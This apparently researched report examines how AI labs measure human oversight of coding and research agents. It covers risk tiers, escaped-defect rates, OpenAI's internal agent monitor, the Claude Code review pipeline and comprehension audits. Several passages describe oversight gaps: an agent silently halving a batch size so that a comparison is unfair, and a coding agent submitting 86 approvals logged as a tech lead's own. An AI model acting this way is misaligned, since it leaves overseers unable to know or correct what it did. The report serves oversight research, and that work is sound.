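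As a safeguard, a company can give unrated systems the highest weight until someone rates them. This will lead to more requests for approval, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests limiting the delay with software that holds only the action that needs a person's approval and lets the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it.

A lab can also re-rate a random sample of its low-weight actions once their effects are clearer. If 1 of 200 sampled actions should have had a weight of 100, about 49 of the 9,801 unapproved routine actions in the worked example were probably serious. Correcting their weights would raise the first week's weighted share from 49 to about 59 per cent. Finding one such case gives only a rough estimate of the total, but it is a good reason to re-rate more than 200 actions.

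The near-duplicate filter example needs a different correction. Each relaunch with a halved batch size would have had a weight of 2, because it changed a setting in one small experiment. The merge that relied on the results had a weight of 40. When a lab uses an experiment to justify a decision with a higher weight, the experiment should get that higher weight too, and someone should then check whether its unapproved steps were sound.

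### Reporting each risk tier separately

A company can avoid numerical weights by sorting actions into tiers and publishing the share of unapproved actions in each. In the worked example, that share would stay at 99 per cent in the routine tier and rise from 0 to 50 per cent in the serious tier, so readers would see at once what had changed.

Reporting each tier separately is also less misleading when the number of actions grows. If the lab's agents take twice as many routine actions and people still approve every serious one, the figures for the two tiers stay the same, but the weighted share rises from 49.3 to 65.8 per cent, which makes it look as if people are overseeing less of the serious work.

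OpenAI monitors its internal coding agents and has reported the resulting alerts by severity. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the monitor covered tens of millions of records of agents' work over five months. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. The alerts flag possible misbehaviour rather than missing approvals, but the format is useful because a single weighted score would have hidden the absence of alerts at the highest level.

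Someone still has to judge where to draw the boundaries between tiers, and a team can keep an action just below a boundary. The top tier may also contain so few actions that percentages mislead. If agents take three top-tier actions in a month and one lacks approval, "1 of 3" is more informative than "33 per cent".

Tiers with counts are better for publication. A weighted share is more useful inside the company, where a manager with 40 teams and four tiers would otherwise have 160 figures to watch. She can use the weighted share to decide which team to look at first, then check that team's tiers to see which approvals are missing.

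## Deciding whether falling human review is lost oversight or a justified saving

When human review per AI-produced change falls, the oversight gap may be widening, or the work may need less human checking than it used to. The fall alone doesn't show which has happened, so a company has to work out what else it would expect to see in each case and then look for it.

### Two readings of the same fall

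Falling review may mean that the company is losing oversight. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep pace because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. As the queue grows, reviewers skim, approve whatever looks plausible, or leave some changes unread. If so, reviewers should catch fewer planted faults than they once did, and review should have fallen for dangerous changes as well as trivial ones. Careful re-examination of old changes should also reveal faults that the earlier level of review would have caught.

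Human review may instead be falling because less of it is needed. Agents may be making fewer mistakes and automated checks catching many of the rest, while people concentrate on changes that could do real harm, much as experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps but interrupt more often. If so, people should be reviewing the riskiest changes at least as thoroughly as before. If the company reviewed a random sample of routine changes at the old level, it should find almost no additional problems.

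How much oversight a company loses when human review falls also depends on how thorough that review was. If reviewers were only skimming, the company loses less than a reader would infer from its coverage figures. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports customers' complaints that many pull requests are skimmed instead of read closely. At Anthropic, 16 per cent of changes received substantive review comments before the company introduced its AI reviewer, and 54 per cent did afterwards.

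Many of the figures that companies collect are consistent with both lost oversight and a justified saving. After developers at Trellis (2026) began to use coding agents heavily in December, output grew by 55 per cent and review comments by about 19 per cent, so each unit of output drew roughly a quarter fewer comments. Reviewers requested about as many changes per pull request as before. This could mean that the code was as good and people read it as carefully, or that the code was worse and people read it less carefully.

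### Counting the faults that get through

An escaped defect is a fault that passes every check and that people find only afterwards, or never. Its expected number depends on three things:

escaped defects = changes × defect rate × (1 − share caught)

The share caught covers every check before the merge, human and automated. Here is an imaginary lab before and after it hands most of its coding to agents:

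| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share with a defect | 5% | 2% |
| Defects per day | 5 | 20 |
| Share caught | 60% | 50% |
| Escaped defects per day | 2 | 10 |
| Escaped defects per 100 changes | 2 | 1 |

The rate of escaped defects per change halves, while the daily number rises fivefold. An engineer deciding whether to rely on a particular change should use the rate, and can trust the change more than before. Anyone responsible for the codebase, or for the model the lab trains with it, should use the daily number. To return to two escaped defects a day at the new volume, the lab would have to catch 90 per cent of defects or reduce its agents' error rate to 0.4 per cent of changes.

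The table also shows that fewer defects got through per change because the agents improved, even though the lab's checks got worse. If the next version's defect rate rose back to 5 per cent, 25 defects a day would get through.

Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the company's merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, and that incidents grew roughly in line with them. Honeycomb now aims to keep each failure easy to contain instead of holding the number of failures flat. That aim is reasonable for a faulty feature that an engineer can switch off, but less so for faulty data that a model has already learned from.

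A company deciding whether to cut human review needs to know how many defects people would catch that automated checks miss. Suppose the lab's 50 per cent comes entirely from automated checks, so that ten defects a day remain. Spending twelve minutes on every change would take people 200 hours a day. If they caught three of the ten, that would be 67 hours of review for each defect caught. Now suppose the lab can pick out 100 risky changes that contain half of the remaining defects. Reading only those would take 20 hours and, at the same catch rate, would find an average of 1.5 defects, or about 13 hours for each. Sixty-seven hours is far too much to spend catching a misaligned button but very little for a corrupted dataset, so the lab should do this calculation separately for each level of severity.

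Adding an automated check can even lower the share of defects caught, if it makes people review less carefully. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk published by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, the speaker warns that people are starting to treat an AI reviewer's approval as proof that code is safe to deploy. For example, if human reviewers catch 60 per cent of defects on their own, but catch only a tenth of what remains after an AI reviewer has caught 50 per cent, the combined share falls to 55 per cent. The speaker's team watches for this over-reliance by tracking how often problems go unaddressed, and has not found much of it so far.

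### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

One team at Anthropic has cut human review on purpose and explained how. Claude writes about 90 per cent of the code for Claude Code, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) or incidents. A typical change goes through these steps:

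1. Before the pull request, Claude runs the tests and the build. A second agent, which has not seen the session that produced the code, reviews the change.
2. Automated tests run on the pull request, and any failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each finding, and the system ranks those that survive by severity.
4. A separate security review follows. Open findings from either review block the merge.
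5. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether nobody, one person or two people must approve.
6. The tests run again on the latest version of the codebase with the change applied.
7. Employees use the new version first, and the team then releases it gradually. The author and an on-call engineer watch for trouble and can switch the feature off, fix it or undo the change.

Some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a critical reply by a developer who writes as paddo, these parts include billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.

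Approval logs can overstate how much people review. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) summarises an audit that Adam Manji, technical lead at the start-up Bashi AI, made of his own account. During a period when merges needed a second person's approval, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals that his account gave to his engineers' pull requests. Of 263 merges, 71 had no other approval. GitHub recorded every approval as Manji's decision, and he had kept no record of which decisions he had made himself. The log showed that people had reviewed 100 per cent of merges, but the true figure could have been as low as 73 per cent.

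The distinction matters more now that companies sell approval by agents as a feature. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced that Claude could approve pull requests where a team's policy allows it. GitHub had introduced a similar feature for its Copilot agent in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Ship*). Anthropic warns that its service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*). A company that uses such a feature should count these merges as AI-approved, even though the agent's approval meets the same requirement that a colleague's used to.

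The policy itself then needs closer human review than most code, because one edited line could remove people from thousands of later decisions. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes a command that prepares and looks after a user's pull request but will not commit changes to files that set rules for agents or reviewers. The user has to commit those by hand.

The team also limited agents to three rounds of review on each other's changes, after one pull request went through more than 50 rounds overnight. After the third round, the reviewer stops and asks the author to rethink the change. This probably saves effort, but a company that adopts such a cap can't cite fewer review rounds as evidence of better code, since the cap would lower the average even if the code stayed the same.

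From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 per cent. The number of reverts may still have risen, because the share must halve to offset a doubling in merges. For example, if the team reverted 5 per cent of 1,000 changes in June and 3 per cent of 2,000 in September, reverts rose from 50 to 60. Even so, a large fall in the revert rate during such rapid growth is what we would expect if reduced human review were a justified saving, and it is the strongest published evidence for that interpretation.

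### Whether it matters that a person looked

Wang and two colleagues call asking whether a human read the code an imprecise proxy for asking what could go wrong with a change and which check is the right one to catch it. They argue that an approval alone is weak evidence of how many faults the reviewer would have caught, and that human review is the wrong check for some faults. For example, a test that runs the code on three operating systems will find a crash that a reader would probably miss. Reviewers' attention is also limited, so an hour spent on a harmless change can't be spent on a dangerous one. And when the team can undo a mistake in minutes, preventing it may take more work than fixing it.

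The growing volume of changes adds to the pressure to review less. In the main codebase that most of Anthropic shares, which is separate from Claude Code's, changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At twelve minutes each, reading them all would take 6,000 hours a day, or 750 reviewers working eight hours a day on nothing else. That makes reading everything impractical, but it doesn't show that reading less is safe. When volume rises twelvefold, the number of escaped defects per change has to fall by 92 per cent to keep the total level.

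Human approval alone is weak evidence of safety, but a company that relies on other checks instead has to show that they catch problems. The Claude Code team offers its revert and incident rates as that evidence. It tracks human approvals per pull request, human comments and the time changes spend waiting for a person, with revert and incident rates as a guardrail. Wang says that if those rates rose, the team would only have moved human effort from reviewing to repairing.

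### Faults that nobody reverts

Reverts and incidents count the faults that somebody notices. The revert rate can fall because fewer faults get through, or because people notice a smaller share of them. In this invented example, both give the same published figures:

| | June | September, better code | September, less noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes with an escaped defect | 100 | 120 | 200 |
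| Share that somebody notices | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Reverts | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Share reverted | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Defects still in the code | 50 | 60 | 140 |

People who read less code have fewer chances to notice its faults, so the last column is a real possibility in any company that cuts review. Other factors could also lower the revert rate. Engineers may start to repair faulty changes instead of undoing them, because an agent can write the repair in minutes. Agents may also split the same work into more pull requests. Recent changes have also had less time to go wrong, which a company can correct for by counting only reverts within, say, 14 days of each merge.

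For Claude Code, "less noticing" seems unlikely to be the main explanation. Employees use each version before customers do, and people tend to notice faults in a widely used product, such as crashes, even when no one has reviewed the code.

Research code gets much less of this help. The near-duplicate filter would have counted as a successful change in every revert and incident figure, even though the comparison behind it was unfair. These figures also miss slow harms, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet or training data that gets slightly worse each month. They also miss any decline in how well staff understand the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's statement that nobody keeps a complete picture of its codebase in mind.

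A defender of the Claude Code approach could reasonably answer that human review missed the halved batch size too, and that asking "which check?" should lead a lab to a monitor that compares runs with the approved plan. Restoring review time on pull requests would therefore often be the wrong remedy. But somebody has to think of a fault before building a check for it. People who read widely without a checklist sometimes find faults that nobody had thought of, so it makes sense to keep some of that reading even where it rarely finds anything.

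The team can also cite its tests of the reviewer. It turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score goes up. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told O'Reilly that her team plots how comprehensive a review is against the share of bugs it finds, and chose a setting with a very high share. That curve directly estimates the "share caught" in the formula, and few companies have such an estimate. But it covers only bugs that people already know about. Similarly, a higher score on past incidents shows that the reviewer has improved at finding the kinds of fault that caused them, but not whether it has improved at finding faults that went unnoticed.

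A lab can look for unknown faults by bringing in a different reviewer. paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude, so they may share mistakes. In paddo's own projects, models from other companies reviewed changes 51 times after Claude had already done so, and found a serious bug in 29 of those reviews. The bugs included a refund that the code counted twice and a path that let one user read another's files. paddo says the numbers are rough. The reviews found 44 serious bugs in total, but in only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some bugs were introduced after Claude's review, and Claude made the final judgement on which findings were real. Still, the reviews found serious faults that no revert or incident had revealed, and a lab could repeat the exercise on a random sample of merged research code for little money.

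### Oversight effectiveness retrospectives

To choose between the two readings, a company needs to estimate how many defects escape, including those that have caused no visible trouble. One metric that Chan and colleagues propose, the "oversight effectiveness retrospective", measures how many AI-produced research outputs have defects and how this varies with the oversight they received. The outputs include pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how agents watched training runs. For each output, the company records whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects it had, how severe they were and when they were found.

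Ordinary records would give a misleading answer, because companies give the closest review to the hardest work. Changes that experts studied for an hour might turn out to have more defects than changes that nobody read, simply because they were more difficult. Assigning the depth of review at random removes this problem. A lab could run the study like this:

1. Define a defect in advance. For an analysis, one definition might be that two runs differ in a setting that the summary doesn't mention.
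2. Draw a random sample of each type of output, within each level of risk.
3. Assign each item at random to automated checks only, an ordinary review of about twelve minutes, or an hour with an expert. For serious changes, make the lab's normal review the minimum and vary the depth only upwards.
4. Record every fault that the reviewers find, and fix it as usual.
5. Three months later, ask people who don't know which review each item received to examine all of them again with equal care, including the items that have caused no trouble.
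6. Compare the number of escaped defects and the time until discovery at each depth, separately for each level of severity.

The results for 3,000 routine changes might be:

| Review before the merge | Changes | Hours of human review | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks only | 1,000 | 0 | 30 |
| Ordinary review | 1,000 | 200 | 28 |
| An hour with an expert | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

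At this lab, ordinary review prevented about two escaped defects, at 100 hours of review per defect, and expert review prevented about 20, at 50 hours per defect. Dropping ordinary review of routine changes looks like a justified saving, especially if the lab spends some of those hours on expert review. But the lab should repeat the study first, because with samples this small, ordinary review could plausibly prevent as many as 17 defects per 1,000 changes, or none. The benefit of expert review is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

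Repeating the study also helps distinguish changes in the agents' work from changes in the reviewing. Chan and colleagues point out that if defects become more frequent while oversight stays the same, the work probably needs more oversight. A lab can therefore keep one depth of review fixed from quarter to quarter. If escaped defects rise in the group that gets a full hour with an expert, the increase is probably caused by the agents' work rather than by hurried reviewers.

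This metric takes the most effort of the oversight metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend to companies. Re-examining 3,000 changes for half an hour each would take 1,500 hours, or more than nine people's work for a month. A lab could have AI reviewers examine the changes first, then have people check the AI reviewers' findings and re-examine a random sample of the rest. Analyses are harder to assess than code because experts may disagree about what counts as a defect, and some defects appear only years later. Two people could judge each analysis separately, and the lab could report how often they disagreed.

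The second examination will miss some faults too. Chan and colleagues warn that existing quality checks may be better at catching human errors than AI ones, which would make agents' work look cleaner than it is. Planting known faults allows the same correction as for monitors. If the examiners find 80 per cent of the planted faults and 30 real defects in the first group, that group probably had about 38.

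Three months is also a long time to leave a fault in place, so outputs that feed into training should have their second examination before the next large run starts.

### Evidence that favours each reading

Shorter reviews, fewer human comments and fewer approvals per change belong on neither side of this table, since both readings predict them.

| What to look at | Favours lost oversight | Favours a justified saving |
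|---|---|---|
| Where review fell | Serious changes as well as routine ones | Routine changes only |
| Why it fell | The queue outgrew the reviewers | The company cut it after testing that routine changes needed less |
| Planted faults | People and automated checks together catch fewer than before | They catch as many or more |
| Extra review of randomly chosen changes | Finds many more faults | Finds hardly any |
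| Later re-examination | Serious escaped defects grow with the volume of work | Their number holds steady or falls while volume grows |
| Time until someone finds an escaped defect | Getting longer | Getting shorter |
| A reviewer from another developer | Often finds serious faults in merged work | Rarely finds any |
| The hours saved | Go into approving still more changes | Go into plans, better checks and close reading of risky work |

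## Testing whether staff still understand the work they approve

In the near-duplicate filter example, the company's records show that a person approved the plan, read the summary and reviewed the code before she merged it, but not whether she could explain the work. Oversight requires understanding as well as control, and a company can't infer understanding from an approval or from the time someone spent reviewing before giving it.

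Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research. If those people can't explain the work, it stops until they can. The proposal responds to the problem that nobody knows what value of a measure such as run length or review time should make a company stop. If review per change falls from 11 minutes to 3, a manager can see the direction but can't tell whether three minutes is too few. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a value at which its published figures would trigger limits. A comprehension audit tests something narrower, whether somebody can explain a particular piece of work, and a company can commit in advance to act on the result.

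### How a comprehension audit works

Auditors examine a "contribution", such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. One contribution may consist of hundreds of commits or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much agents did.

1. Auditors with expert knowledge spend months inside the company, where they learn its systems and follow its plans, code and experiments.
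2. They choose some contributions at random, and others because the work is important or people seem to have reviewed it too little.
3. They study each contribution without telling the team. They may use AI to learn about it, but they have to understand it well enough to lead the discussion themselves.
4. They give the team short notice, so that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch. If the team misses the deadline for the meeting, the contribution goes on hold.
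5. The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers, and they have to say if they learned something only after the work was finished.
6. The auditors grade each area and write a report, which the team can correct or appeal against.

The auditors expect thorough knowledge of the design, the code's behaviour and the process behind the result, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They don't expect anyone to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the industry as a whole understands. At least one person has to answer adequately on each important aspect, but no one has to know everything.

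The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or knowledge lost when an employee left. One critical gap is enough for a failure.

### An audit of the near-duplicate filter

Suppose auditors choose the filter from the example. The researcher and the engineer who maintains the training-data code both attend. Bodkin and colleagues describe each grade in words, but a company could also use points. Here each answer earns 0, 1 or 2 points, and passing requires at least 9 out of 12 and full marks on both critical questions.

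| Question | Area | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the filter run, and what depends on its output? | Design | The engineer explains this correctly | 2 |
| Which documents count as near-duplicates? (critical) | Code | The researcher states the rule and gives an example that it wrongly removes | 2 |
| What happens if the filter can't read a file? | Code | The engineer thinks it skips the file but isn't sure | 1 |
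| What differed between the six runs? (critical) | Process | The researcher says only the strength of the filter | 0 |
| How does the improvement compare with the difference between repeat runs? | Findings | The researcher gives both figures | 2 |
| What result would have made you reject the filter? | Analysis | The researcher names the minimum gain she had set beforehand | 2 |

An auditor follows up on the fourth answer by asking what the agent changed before it relaunched the crashed runs. The researcher says the agent changed nothing, but according to the logs, it halved the batch size. The team scores 9 and still fails, because the researcher did not know how the agent had produced the result she relied on.

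Follow-up questions also expose a misunderstanding in one of the two fictional cases that Bodkin and colleagues use as illustrations. People have reviewed every pull request in the project, and the team gives a good description of its system for ranking trained models until an auditor asks about runs that stop early. The team's leader says the system leaves those runs out, but the code fills in their missing results with the median of the completed runs.

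If the researcher had known about the halved batch size and judged it harmless, she would have passed, even if she was wrong. The auditors would only have recommended a fairer comparison. This rule gives people less reason to hide mistakes, but a pass is therefore not evidence that the filter works.

After the failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the filter, including internal use of a model trained with it. An executive is made responsible for fixing the problem. The team repeats the comparison with equal batch sizes and shows the auditors that it understands the result. An appeal doesn't lift the pause. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to roll back the affected releases. No individual should face discipline or a worse performance review.

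### The proposed pilot

Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot in which two external auditors carry out at least 22 audits, with no binding consequences for failure. They have not yet run a trial. If 10 per cent of contributions would fail, auditing 22 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). If 5 per cent would fail, the chance is only 68 per cent. Even if all 22 passed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 13 per cent.

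One criterion for success is that the auditors, grading separately, agree on at least 90 per cent of their ratings. This is too easy to meet if nearly every area passes. Two auditors who each failed 5 per cent of areas at random would agree about 90.5 per cent of the time, so the pilot should also report how often the auditors agree on failures.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot with no bad results could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit can't detect when they don't. A company could tell which is true by also auditing a few capable employees who had no part in the work, with the same short notice. If they passed too, the audit would be measuring how fast people can study the work once they are notified.

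### Experiments on understanding AI-assisted work

Recent experiments give some reason to expect gaps in understanding. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior developers to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, analysed results from 55 students who solved three programming problems using either ChatGPT or a web search, then answered questions about them from memory.

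In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers each write one program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted four faults in each program and asked the participant who wrote it to find them.

| Experiment | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Quiz score | 50% | 67% |
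| Bergh and Vassar | Recall straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Bergh and Vassar | Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Oertel and colleagues | Planted faults found | 80% | 88.5% |

The students with ChatGPT did better on the programming, scoring 89 per cent compared with 69 per cent for the others, but they remembered less of what they had done.

Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted Shen and Tamkin's trial, reports that the largest gap was on debugging questions, which test a skill reviewers need. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. The four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. These groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach.

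Oertel and colleagues also tested people on code they had never seen. People found only 66.9 per cent of the faults in it and took about twice as long as with their own code. Directing an AI therefore left people with more understanding than a stranger would have, though less than if they had written the code themselves. A researcher who approves an agent's work after reading half a page probably has an understanding closer to the stranger's. On these small tasks, the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added 30 seconds to the search for faults, but people also missed more faults.

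Agents may weaken understanding more than chatbots do, because they leave people less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a browser game. Some used an agent that edited their files, and the rest used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent users met more of the requirements but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Among the agent users, the six who let edits through automatically averaged 62 per cent, while the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 per cent, though those seven also knew more about web programming to begin with.

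Other studies found no clear harm. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, saw no difference in comprehension when 20 students read short programs with or without AI, but most scores were near the maximum, which left little room for a difference. Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found that an AI assistant improved students' work on an existing codebase without changing how well they understood it. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), 75 people took over someone else's code, and the results were not significantly different when the original developer had used AI. This is reassuring about the code, but the experiment did not test how well the original developers understood it.

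*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that the randomised experiments are small and mostly involve students and novices. All of these studies tested people on code, so they don't show whether a researcher understands an analysis that an agent ran for her. The results justify testing staff at AI companies but can't be used to predict how many would fail.

### Cost and rehearsed answers

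The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting setup. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. The same 1,000 hours would cover 5,000 twelve-minute code reviews, less than a sixth of the changes that Anthropic's main codebase received each day in September. Money is a weak objection for a company of that size, but finding auditors is harder. They need expertise comparable to the staff's, and the few organisations that could supply them mostly depend on AI companies voluntarily giving them access.

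Staff may also rehearse, since a team whose release depends on the result has a strong reason to prepare even if no individual faces punishment. Short notice and unscripted follow-up questions make rehearsing harder, and auditors look for written evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. A company could still have agents write briefing notes on every contribution for staff to memorise. Staff who learn enough from the notes to handle unexpected questions do gain some understanding of the work, but only after they have approved it.

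### Staff who never understood the whole codebase

In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts and other accounts by practitioners. They point out that developers were reusing libraries and pasting in code they didn't fully understand long before AI wrote any of it. They argue that one person's ignorance isn't necessarily a problem if a colleague has the knowledge, but it becomes one when nobody on the team does.

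Comprehension audits already allow for this, because they test what a team knows about one contribution. The objection does show that the results need a baseline. If a fifth of contributions failed, the company wouldn't know whether AI was responsible or as many would have failed in 2022. It could audit some older, human-written work for comparison, though the people who wrote that work will have forgotten some details.

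### Whether understanding at a higher level is enough

Few programmers read the machine code that a compiler translates their programs into. In *You Already Live in an Illusion. Get Over It*, Schmidt (2026) argues that engineers have always trusted stable layers they didn't understand, and that AI-written code will become another. On this view, an auditor who asks staff about the code is testing knowledge they no longer need.

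Critics reply that AI models are not compilers. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) points out that a compiler faithfully translates a program, while a language model's output can vary by design. htmx's *code is cheap* adds that programmers keep the source code they give a compiler, but usually don't keep the instructions they give a model.

For oversight, how much a request leaves open matters more than whether the agent's output varies. An agent that halved the batch size every time would be predictable but would still spoil the comparison. A compiler's choices shouldn't change what a program does, but the researcher's one-paragraph request left the agent to decide what counted as a duplicate and how to deal with a crash, and either decision could change the result.

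*Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming* takes the middle position that people should understand the layer that matters for the decision they are making. For the filter, staff need to understand the rule for removing documents and the settings of all six runs, but not the syntax of the code. An auditor could reasonably drop questions about anything that a reliable automatic check covers. Such checks will probably cover more over time, but somebody still has to understand what each one covers.

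Research may need more than a comprehension audit, which mainly tests whether people can explain a result. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) recommends that research communities also keep the ability to criticise a result and to reproduce the argument without AI. To test the last ability, a lab could give researchers a small failed experiment once a year and ask them to find the fault without AI.

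## Reading the figures that AI companies have published

AI companies have published few of the measures described so far. The figure they give most often is the share of their code that AI writes, usually as a single percentage in an earnings call or an interview. Four questions help a reader work out what such a percentage shows about oversight:

1. What is it a share of: lines or changes, new code or all code?
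2. How did the company decide which code to credit to AI?
3. Which codebase and which period does it cover?
4. Did people review the code, and how closely?

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the figure covers only new code. If a company with 100 million lines of human-written code adds 10 million more, and AI writes 75 per cent of those, AI has written only about 7 per cent of the whole codebase.

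EconoTimes contrasts Google's figure with a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42 per cent of the code they contributed in 2025. The 33-point gap doesn't measure Google's lead over the industry, because the survey covered an earlier period, relied on estimates and included code that AI had only assisted.

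The starting point also affects how fast the share seems to grow. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, compared the 75 per cent with around 30 per cent in 2025, a rise of about 45 percentage points. Pichai compared it with 50 per cent the previous autumn, a rise of 25 points. Both starting figures may be right, since the share was climbing during 2025.

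On review, Google's statement implies that people approve all of the AI's code, but it doesn't show how closely they read it.

These are the main figures since 2024:

| Date published | Company | Figure | What it counts | What the company said about people's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | Over 25% | New code that AI generated | Engineers review it |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | "70, 80, 90%" | Code written at Anthropic | Engineers still have jobs |
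| October 2025 | Anthropic | 90% | Code on "many teams" | Nothing specific |
| February 2026 | Google | About 50% | "Our code", written by coding agents | Engineers review it |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code that AI generated | Engineers approve it |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Code merged as of May that Claude wrote | Engineers direct and review |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | 8 times | Lines merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | Human review has become a bottleneck |
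| September 2026 | OpenAI | 3.1 | Agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August | People set priorities and often step in on long tasks |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Over $600 | The median researcher's daily use of agents, at customer prices | As above |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | 26% | Measured research work that AI led in August | People supervise |
| November 2026 | Google DeepMind | None | Agents control some computing power and choose experiments | People keep oversight |

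### Google's share of AI-generated code

The first Google figure came from an earnings call in October 2024, when Pichai said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024). In February 2026 Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that coding agents write about 50 per cent of "our code", which Google's engineers then review, according to Computer Weekly. "Our code" could mean the whole codebase, although Pichai's figures make new code the more likely meaning. "Coding agents" is also narrower than Pichai's "AI", which includes tools that finish a line as a programmer types.

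The distinction between agents and other AI tools matters for oversight. A programmer who accepts a suggested line has usually just written the line above it and knows what should come next, whereas an engineer who approves an agent's finished change may be seeing the code for the first time. In April Pichai described a move towards "agentic workflows", in which AI systems work with increasing autonomy, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. How people check AI-generated code may therefore have changed more since 2024 than the percentages suggest.

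A rise in the share of code written by AI matters for oversight even if people review everything. When an agent writes a change, the reviewer may be the only person who has thought about the code, whereas two people have thought about it when one engineer writes it and another reviews it. If a company adds the same amount of code each year and the AI share rises from 25 to 75 per cent, the amount of new code with no human author to explain it triples, while review coverage stays at 100 per cent.

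Fraga (2026), in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*, reports that Pichai no longer considers the percentage of code written by AI relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality. It makes sense to stop relying on the percentage, because it can hardly rise further once AI writes nearly all the code. Productivity figures can't replace information about review, but quality figures could if they include faults that reviewers missed.

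In November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the Gemini models, said that AI agents control part of the laboratory's computing power and decide which experiments to run for the next model. The laboratory has not said how large that part is or which experiments it covers, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). The size matters because giving agents 2 per cent of the computing power may be a trial, whereas agents directing 40 per cent would be choosing much of the laboratory's research.

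Kavukcuoglu also told the *Financial Times* that AI systems helping to improve their successors were a major factor in Google's faster releases, which included four versions of Gemini 4 between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) also reports his assurance that people will keep oversight of the process. Readers have no way to check that assurance, though they can check the release dates.

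Meta's public figure is a target. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of the year. A target gives employees a reason to use AI even where it doesn't help, so a company that reaches its target may have changed its engineers' habits more than its output.

### The dispute over Anthropic's 90 per cent

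In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

It wasn't clear whose code he meant. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction as a claim about all code. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code and only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence for the exact numbers, but if he meant all code, the forecast clearly failed.

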